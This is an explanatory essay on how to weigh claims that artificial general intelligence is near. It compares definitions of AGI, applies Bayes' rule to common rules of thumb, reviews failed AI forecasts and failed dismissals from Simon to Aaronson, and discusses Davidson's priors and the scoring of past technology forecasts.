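# Hype and substance in claims that artificial general intelligence is near

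## What "near" means and how to test a rule of thumb

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in a 1997 paper that attracted little notice. A few years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase when a colleague needed a title for a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem. The term stayed marginal in the field until companies adopted it. DeepMind used it in its first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI built its mission around it from 2015, as Kahn recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026).

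Some of the people who run or supply AI companies now say that AGI is close or already here. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested as much about its new model, Astra, in September 2026. Others expect to wait decades. Outsiders who have to judge between these views mostly rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb that use one visible sign to tell whether a technology is near. Examples are that such promises have failed before, that the people building the technology ought to know, and that nobody would spend this much on something that isn't coming. Each might be good evidence, weak evidence or none. Testing them requires defining terms first, because people who say that AGI is near disagree about what AGI is and what has to happen before it counts as having arrived.

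### Several definitions, several verdicts

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on jobs, but it doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform or how much work counts as "most".

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaces a single threshold for AGI with five levels. A general system is Emerging if it does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, Competent if it reaches the median of skilled adults, Expert if it reaches their 90th percentile, Exceptional if it reaches their 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. The system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, and physical tasks do not count.

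*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard. It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people to score AI systems from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of forecasters a much stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a system on commercial sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

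These definitions give different verdicts on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, even if everyone agrees on what it could do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that year that the leading language models were already AGI, because generality is what matters and the models had it. Morris and colleagues put the same generation of chatbots at the lowest level of AGI, Emerging, rating them competent at short essays and simple code but below that at mathematics and factual accuracy. On the Hendrycks scale, GPT-4 scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. Morris and colleagues match the threshold in OpenAI's charter to their Exceptional level, which no general system had reached. A model that fell short of the median skilled adult on most tasks could hardly meet a definition that requires beating the 90th percentile in every occupation.

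In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper on GPT-4 titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, and an argument followed. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

How a system rates depends partly on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is judged against that of adults who are fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, compares systems across ten mental faculties with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A model could score above the median of that sample in reasoning and still do worse than most people who reason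 for a living.

The term has also come to cover fewer kinds of tasks while implying a higher level of ability. Early ideas of a generally intelligent machine included physical work such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. When robots proved clumsy, common definitions shrank to what a person can do at a computer, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who say AGI now mean what he would call superintelligence, a machine well beyond any human.

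Other definitions of AGI were made up for a particular conversation or contract. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, how long it would be before an AI could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already arrived, then added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. In the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. Kahn, who describes this exchange, also cites a report that a 2023 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. A headline reading "AGI achieved" could be based on either definition.

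### Four events that "near" can refer to

Fixing the definition still leaves the question of what is supposed to happen. At least four different events go under the same phrase:

- A capability exists in a laboratory: some system, probably inside the company that built it, can do the work.
- A product works: people who did not build the system can rely on it for a job, lawfully and at a price they will pay.
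- Use is widespread: most of those who could use the product do.
- The economy changes: productivity, employment or prices move enough to show in the statistics.

This scheme is a slightly finer version of one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Language models largely drafted that RAND report, and human researchers directed and checked the work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan likewise separates the product from its adoption. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law: a company trains a better language model, somebody builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms widely adopt the tool. The economic change would come later still, in what a contract costs or how many junior lawyers a firm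 hires.

Each gap has different obstacles. Price alone can hold up a product. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, early 2025) reports on o3, an OpenAI model that had made a large jump on a well-known set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle cost about $30 in the efficient setting and could cost about $3,000 in the other. The capability existed, but few people would have paid for it. In the later gaps, the obstacles are retraining, reorganisation and law. The events also need not happen in order. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, when Morris and colleagues would have given it their lowest grade.

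Several definitions of AGI implicitly include one of these events. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anybody deploys it, so a system could qualify in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute requires commercial sale and caps the cost, so only a product could qualify. The charter's definition is harder to place. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that outperforming humans at most valuable work describes the state of the world more than any property of a system. For example, they say an AI could not do a medical researcher's whole job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which people should not do, however capable it is.

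Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour before 2045. These predictions are about different events, and Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right. The two forecasters could even give identical descriptions of the world in 2035: a system in a laboratory that passes the computer scientist's tests, some good products, patchy adoption, and employment figures that have changed little.

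Better definitions will not settle every disagreement, because some are about how the world works. Sarma and colleagues also note that people in the same organisation, with the same data and the same definition, often reach very different dates. Even people who agree on when the capability will exist may disagree on how long it will take to spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, as with earlier general-purpose technologies. In American manufacturing, the standard example, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI could spread faster, because software needs no new wiring and can reach every customer at once, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

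### Hype

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them. A claim that later proves true was still hype if its speaker could not support it with evidence at the time.

Suppose a company announces that its model can do a week of engineering unaided, but has tested it only on jobs that take an hour. The announcement is hype even if it turns out to have been true, in which case anyone who relied on it was lucky.

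A single episode can involve both real progress and hype. In January 2026 a social network called Moltbook drew wide attention because more than a million AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) seemed to be talking to one another on it. Security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that people had largely directed. Sarma and colleagues conclude that agents were advancing rapidly and that claims about them can easily go beyond the evidence.

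A vague term makes hype easier. Kahn reports the complaint that companies like the word AGI because nobody can pin it down, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik has called it "a very good marketing slogan". Narayanan and Kapoor add that the incentives to declare some system AGI are enormous, since valuations, customers and recruits may depend on it. None of this makes the claims false. If a speaker would have made a claim whatever the facts were, the claim is pure hype and carries no information, so it shouldn't change what a listener believes. Many sceptics go further and treat hype as a reason to expect failure, but that requires evidence that technologies with a lot of hype arrive less often than those with little.

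Dismissals of AI can also go further than the evidence supports. Burnell and colleagues think people often underestimate today's AI tools as well as overhype them. They attribute both errors to a lack of good measurement.

### The rules of thumb, and one test for all of them

The heuristics that come up most often are these:

- Past failures: people have promised thinking machines before and been wrong, so they are wrong again.
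- Past dismissals: experts have called things impossible shortly before somebody did them, so present doubts deserve little weight.
- Insiders' word: those who work for, lead, fund or supply the companies see the most and should be believed, or have the most to sell and should not.
- Expert opinion: the best available guide is what researchers, or forecasters with good records, expect on average.
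- Demonstrations and test scores: what a machine does on stage or in an examination it will soon do at work.
- Everyday use: a technology is near when ordinary people get real work out of it, and far off until then.
- Money and attention: investors would not put in such sums without good reason, or else the sums are the mark of a bubble.

Two of these point both ways, depending on who is speaking. What all of them lack is a number for how far the sign should move anyone. Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability for revising a belief on new evidence, supplies one:

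posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds a person holds before seeing the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the sign appears when the technology is near, divided by how often it appears when the technology is not near.

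Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within some stated period. A sign then appears that came before 90% of real arrivals in the past, which sounds impressive. It also appeared in 60% of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Odds of 1 to 9 become odds of 1.5 to 9, which is 1 to 6, and that is a probability of about 14%. Counting imaginary cases gives the same answer:

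| Out of 1,000 cases | Technology near | Not near | Share near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 90 | 540 | 14.3% |
| Sign does not appear | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The 540 false alarms far outnumber the 90 real arrivals. People who argue from a heuristic tend to quote the 90% and leave out the 60%, which is usually harder to find because fewer histories are written about failures. Raising a 10% prior to even odds requires the first rate to be nine times the second, as with a sign that appears in 90% of arrivals and only 10% of failures.

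The second row of the table shows that when the sign fails to appear, the probability drops from 10% to under 3%, a factor of almost four. A sign can therefore be fairly strong evidence when it is missing, even if it is weak evidence when present. Heavy investment might be such a sign, because nearly every technology on the verge of success attracts it, but so do plenty of other technologies.

Several weak signs can add up if they are independent. Three signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which raises a probability of 10% to about 27%. But if a company makes an announcement, newspapers report it and investors buy shares because of the reports, that is close to one sign counted three times, and the probability should rise only to about 14%.

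The test does not provide a starting probability. A person who began at 50% would move to 60% on the same sign, so two people can agree entirely about the evidence and remain far apart. Forecasters often choose a starting point by finding a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and using its base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. The result depends on the class chosen. AGI belongs to both "predictions of human-level AI" and "technologies on which large companies staked their future", which would give very different base rates.

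Estimating the likelihood ratio also requires past cases, and under the stricter definitions of AGI there is no agreed case of it having arrived. The figures therefore have to come from other technologies or from narrower achievements in AI. They also have to concern the same event, because a sign that a laboratory capability is close may not be a sign that the economy is about to change. Any ratio estimated this way will be rough, but distinguishing 1.5 from 10 is often enough. A ratio of 1.5 raises a 10% prior to only about 14%, while a ratio of 10 raises it to about 53%.

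## Episodes from history: failed promises and failed dismissals

The rules of thumb about past failures and past dismissals both rest on stories. Most of these stories are broadly true, but people often repeat them with the wrong date, a doubtful quotation or the next sentence left out, which affects how strong they are as evidence.

### Promises of thinking machines

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared it with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon made four predictions. The first was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same ten years, computers would discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music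 that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

Chess is the easiest of the four predictions to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, so the win Simon expected within ten years took forty, as Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) points out. Simon did have some evidence for his optimism. His own group had a program that proved mathematical theorems, another machine played checkers fairly well, and a computer in Illinois composed music. He also warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech, so it didn't represent scientific opinion in general.

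Simon later made his most quoted promise, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*. In the sentence after the promise, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem-solving, and in services where people need to meet face to face. He was describing what machines could technically do, and did not expect an economy without workers. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon even meant human-level intelligence. The forecast failed on this milder reading too, since no machine in 1980 came close to meeting it.

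In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His descriptions differ a little, but his central estimate became about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970.

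Newspapers went further than most researchers. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network (a system that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units). The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. On 13 July the Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the headline and describes the device as a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images.

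The best-known promise may never have been made. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Marvin Minsky of MIT had told him to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at once, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said Darrach had made the quotation up. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot it described, said Darrach had described seeing things he never saw.

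Minsky's denial has weak points too. He later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest such statement Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977. An undisputed example of Minsky's optimism is his published prediction from 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved".

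### The AI winters, and speech recognition

Funders lost patience with AI research in stages. In 1966 an advisory committee told the US government that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then cancelled its funding for such projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published mathematical proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and funding for that research fell to almost nothing. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a critical report on AI, and the government ended its support for the field at all but two universities. The American defence research agency cut its AI funding at around the same time.

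Many histories call this the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall after disappointed hopes. Accounts differ on when it happened and, to some extent, on whether it did. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, described the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes", because useful applications kept overall funding up.

Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists to one narrow job. One of them configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Sales across the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. At a panel in 1984, the researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI Winter", which is where the term comes from. The market for expert systems collapsed a few years later.

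Muehlhauser concludes that most of the hype of the 1980s was about commercial products such as expert systems and had little to do with human-level AI. If he is right, the two AI winters followed the failure of different claims. A few researchers in the 1960s expected general intelligence and did not get it, while companies in the 1980s expected expert systems to spread much further than they did, although some of them worked.

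Promises about speech recognition went on for longer. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on it for decades, admits in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that in the 1990s he and his colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year. He also recalls Bill Gates's public forecasts, which a blogger collected in 2005. At different times Gates expected speech recognition to become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015.

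The technology did eventually arrive, but it took nearly thirty years longer than promised and, as Pieraccini says, required a completely different underlying technology. Someone who predicted each year that it would not arrive that year would have been right every time until it did, and wrong in the year when the prediction mattered.

### Dismissals that failed

By his own account in 1908, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901, after a poor season of glider tests, that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. His forecast was too long by a factor of about twenty, even though hardly anyone knew more about the problem than he did.

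Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, addressed the British Association on 11 September 1933. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable in the Otago Daily Times, reported him as saying that experiments had proved hopes of releasing the energy of nature by splitting atoms to be "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about the speech. He later wrote that experts who announce that something cannot be done had always irritated him. In the usual telling, within a day he had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split.

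What Rutherford meant is uncertain, because the cable is only a one-sentence summary. He may have meant that no method would ever work, which was wrong. Or he may have meant the method of 1933, which was hopeless as a source of power because nearly all the particles physicists fired at a target missed. He cannot have been rejecting the chain reaction, because nobody had yet suggested it to him. Szilard had the idea but no material that would sustain the reaction. The first self-sustaining reaction came in December 1942, so if "near" means a working device, the gap was nine years rather than one day.

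In a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. Aaronson revisits this dismissal in *On being wrong about AI*. In his defence, he writes that hardly any experts foresaw what larger neural networks would do, and that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to find a revolutionary key to intelligence, which did not happen. He adds that even in hindsight he knows of no principle from which he could have predicted the progress. The machine-learning researcher Misha Belkin commented that in 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood the theory of learning reasonably well, and that the theory seemed to rule out such progress for the foreseeable future.

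Aaronson still thinks he was wrong to ask for evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from people who assumed that things would stay much the same. In 2014 it occurred to him that one could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed the experts had some good reason for not trying.

Aaronson's case differs from Wright's because powered flight has been achieved and AGI, under the stricter definitions, has not. A commenter on Aaronson's post maintained that "radically uncertain" was still the right position on superhuman AI. Events did refute the expectation Aaronson had let himself slip into, that nothing much would happen soon.

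The journalist Dylan Matthews has retracted a similar judgement. After a conference in 2015, he wrote that worries about AI were distracting a charitable movement from the world's poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now calls this obviously wrong and lists the rules of thumb that misled him. He doubted the worries because only a small community took them seriously. Mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers were doing nothing about them, and he assumed they would have noticed anything so large. He also distrusted ideas that took a lot of imagination to think about.

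He has replaced these with a rule of giving much more credence to the people who saw it coming. That is reasonable up to a point, but he mentions the Extropians as a case where the same style of reasoning went badly wrong. They were a circle of technological optimists in the 1990s who also tended to make wild-seeming predictions.

### What the stories can prove

The failed forecasts of Simon, Newell and Minsky show that confidence among AI researchers is only modest evidence that AGI is near, though these failures don't show that it must be far off. All three were as well informed as anybody and had working programs to point to, yet they were wrong by decades. Their mistake could easily recur. In 1982 Fortune magazine called it the "first-step fallacy": researchers got a simple system to work and took it for the first step towards a practical intelligent machine, then found that the number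 of possibilities to search exploded when the problem grew. It is hard for researchers to tell at the time whether a first step will lead any further.

This is a good argument for discounting such confidence, but not for taking it as a sign that AGI is far away.

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attacks the cruder version of this argument, which says that worries about AI are mistaken because people once worried about something harmless, such as coffee. A single case shows only that such worries can be wrong, which everyone knew. Other worries came true, such as those about tobacco and lead in petrol, which people took too lightly. Anyone using the past as a guide would have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, and hardly anybody who makes the argument has tried to count them.

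Alexander adds that if a speaker went looking for cases on one side, the listener learns almost nothing from hearing one, because the search would have turned one up whatever the overall record was like. The listener would learn a little more from a case drawn at random. Simon's chess forecast and Rutherford's "moonshine" remark are far from random picks, since they are famous for failing so badly.

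The history of AI contains fewer independent failures than the joke that AGI has been twenty years away for seventy years implies. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that the most common forecast was 15 to 25 years, but Muehlhauser reports that a search for published individual forecasts of human-level AI turned up only three from between 1971 and 1992. Optimism was not universal even at its peak. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. The main failure looks more like one episode, from 1956 to about 1973, among a few researchers who knew one another, so counting each quotation from it as a separate failure would overstate the record.

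It is too early to call some AI warnings false alarms, though people often compare forecasters to the boy who cried wolf and say they have raised the alarm too often to be worth listening to. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might come in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that a false alarm before 2043. Other warnings were statements of risk. Someone who gives each of ten events a 10% chance should expect about nine of them not to happen, so nine that didn't happen would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

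The comparison with older scares is also inexact. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once saw everything from trains to electricity as the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that rail travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after the wires had killed several people. But those were fears of local harm, and the fear of electric wires was well founded.

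When the same person has repeatedly predicted dates that proved wrong, as Gates did with speech recognition, listeners should trust that person's next date less. If a boy cries wolf every night, whether or not there is a wolf, his cry has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the villagers' estimate of the danger. The villagers in the fable made the mistake of treating the cry as a sign of safety.

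Alexander noticed that he had enjoyed an argument with the same flaw. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns of the technology's dangers, tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard to make people less sure that superintelligence is impossible. Alexander's hostile paraphrase is that at least one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is too. The story refutes only someone who is absolutely certain, and few people are. Nobody tells conference audiences about the many things that experts correctly called impossible, such as perpetual motion.

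An expert's dismissal probably makes it somewhat less likely that a technology is near. Suppose, with invented figures, that leading experts dismiss 30% of the technologies that are about to arrive and 80% of those that are not. The likelihood ratio of a dismissal is then 30 divided by 80, or about 0.4, which lowers a probability of 10% to 4%. Cases like Wright's would occur regularly, but it would still be right to lower one's estimate on hearing an expert's doubts.

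The reasons a forecast failed are more useful than a count of failures. Some people saw the problems with early AI at the time. John Pierce of Bell Labs debated McCarthy and Minsky in 1961 and was not persuaded. Minsky said that the IBM 704, with more memory, might possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. (A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times as fast.) Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see such bets settled. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component has a simple job and groups of components work together, which is close to a description of a neural network. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the methods then in use, which Muehlhauser finds largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

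Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject in those years, mostly talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He acknowledges that he made this guess knowing how things turned out, so he may be overestimating his own judgment. Still, his guess suggests that in the 1960s the technology itself was better evidence than the forecasters' reputations.

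### Seventy years of failure, as a number

Nobody has built AGI in about seventy years of trying, at least by the stricter definitions. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out how much that should lower expectations. He defines AGI as a program, or set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He asks what someone should expect if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field began, and each year learned only how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI existed yet.

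The simplest version treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let p be the chance that a sensible person would have given to success in the very first year. Having that belief is like having already watched 1/p trials, one of which succeeded. If p is 1/300, for instance, it is like having seen one success in 300. Then n real years go by without success. The total is now n + 1/p trials, still with a single success among them, so

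chance of success next year = 1 / (n + 1/p)

The period from 1956 to 2026 is 70 years long. The table shows the formula's result for several values of p, along with the chance of success within the following ten years under the same model.

| First-year chance (p) | Next year, after 70 failures | Within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/72, or 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 1/120, or 0.83% | 7.8% |
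| 1/100 | 1/170, or 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370, or 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070, or 0.09% | 0.9% |

In the top row, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance from 50% to 1.4%. But hardly anyone could defend starting at 50%. It implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within ten years of starting, which is more optimistic than Simon was. Davidson prefers values of p between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. With p at 1/300, seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, and another seventy would lower it to 0.23%. By contrast, raising p from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the present chance by more than six.

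Seventy years without AGI would not surprise someone who had expected a long wait. Anyone who thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the next decade therefore needs a reason besides the record of failure, such as a belief that the problem was always going to take centuries. That belief may be a good one, but the seventy years do little to support it.

One setting in the model controls how firmly a person holds the starting belief. At Davidson's preferred value, which the formula above uses, someone who starts at 1/100 moves to 1/150 after 50 failures. Someone much less sure of the starting figure would drop to 1/600, and someone much surer would move only to 1/105. Davidson finds both extremes unreasonable, and within the range he favours the choice makes little difference.

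### Which past cases to compare

The result now depends on p, which nobody can observe. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. The one he finds most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years, and derives values from 1/50 down to 1/300, which is cautious because the list leaves out fields that failed. The second class is inventions that transformed work and society, which are so rare that p should be below about 1/130. The third is notable mathematical conjectures, where an open problem has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson trusts it least because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI.

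Davidson uses his fourth class to rule out absurdly high estimates. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and if each had a high yearly chance of success, the world would be getting several every decade. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post of Davidson's introduction, pointed out that the same estimate should apply to mind reading, or to medicine that extends life faster than people age. Anyone who finds the figure too high for those needs a reason to treat AGI differently. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the model, objected that a "first trial" of AGI is too unclear an idea to have a probability, and called the approach useless. Davidson describes his arguments for the value of p as fairly weak and says that reasonable people could differ from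 him by a factor of three or more.

The estimate also depends on which years are counted. Researchers in 1960 had machines far too slow for the methods that later worked, so their failures may be weak evidence about the present. Davidson tries starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. This raises the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 from 8.9% to 12% if p is 1/100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if p is 1/300.

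Davidson's estimate changes more when effort is measured in computing power instead of years. If each fixed percentage increase in the computing power behind the largest systems counts as a trial, recent years contain far more trials than the 1960s did, and the coming years will contain even more. This raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Averaging over the different versions, he arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

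None of these versions accounts for what AI systems can do. The person in isolation would give the same forecast whether the best program of the day could barely play checkers or could pass a bar exam. Davidson says that for some people, the abilities of current systems are the most important evidence. In 2021, he thought that leaving this evidence out made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems still fell so far short of AGI. Later progress could justify higher figures. If the table's 2.6% for the next ten years is the prior probability, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it to about 21%.

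In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) writes that many people used to dismiss predictions of human-level AI within a few decades as armchair speculation and asked for solid evidence, such as clear empirical trends. He shares some of that instinct but doubts that it still supports the view that human-level AI is far off.

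## Old forecasts, counted and scored

Famous failures such as Simon's chess forecast can't show how often forecasts fail, because hardly anyone repeats the ones that came out roughly right. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a whole list of old forecasts, good and bad, and scoring each one. They have done this for technology forecasts going back to the 1960s and for AI forecasts only a year or two old.

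### What a score depends on

To score a forecast, somebody has to turn it into a claim with a deadline and decide whether the claim came true by then. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true. Scoring takes judgment, so two people can score the same list and get very different results.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The figure comes from a list of 147 predictions. A supporter counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Dan Luu, a programmer, checked the same list and scored it at 7%. Without the 12 near misses, Kurzweil's score would still be 78%, so leniency about dates explains only a little of the gap. The rest comes from disagreement about what Kurzweil predicted and whether it has happened.

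Vague wording leaves room for this kind of disagreement. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found that their graders often had to guess which features a forecaster had in mind, and different graders may have guessed differently. Forecasters also hedge. Where a source said that a weapon might be available by 2020 if some line of research went well, Kott and Perconti scored the bolder claim that it would be available, because they needed a plain claim to score.

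A hit rate also depends on how difficult the forecasts were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions and makes very cautious ones himself. Someone who predicted every year that nothing unusual would happen would also score well, but those predictions would not be very informative.

The choice of whom to score can also affect the results. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and all of them did badly. Among those he could score numerically, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. For contrast, he added a few people he remembered as having been right, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got 50%. He admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

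Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, judged past forecasters more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He had commissioned a research firm to score the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov scored well and Heinlein poorly. Karnofsky concluded that the record gave no reason to dismiss attempts to look decades ahead.

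Karnofsky and Luu could both be right, since they scored different people. Luu's more useful finding is that the forecasters who did worst applied one big idea to every subject, while those who did better knew one field in detail and had learned from their earlier mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was that exponential growth would continue and speed up. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He started from a gain of almost half a year per year, but the true figure was about 0.3 worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

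### Technology forecasts in general

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant the panellist couldn't imagine what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

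About 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel gave its best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, and its worst to those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. That sentence is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, inferred their confidence from a second list in the book. They gave the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list odds as high as 5 to 1, or 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more than 83% likely. Fewer than half of the items on the main list happened.

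The list can still be useful as evidence. How useful depends on how often comparable innovations arrived when Kahn and Wiener had not called them very likely, and Muehlhauser points out that no such baseline exists. If 20% of them did, being on the list would have raised the odds of arrival from 1:4 to about 4:5, a likelihood ratio of 3.3. If 40% did, the ratio would be only 1.2.

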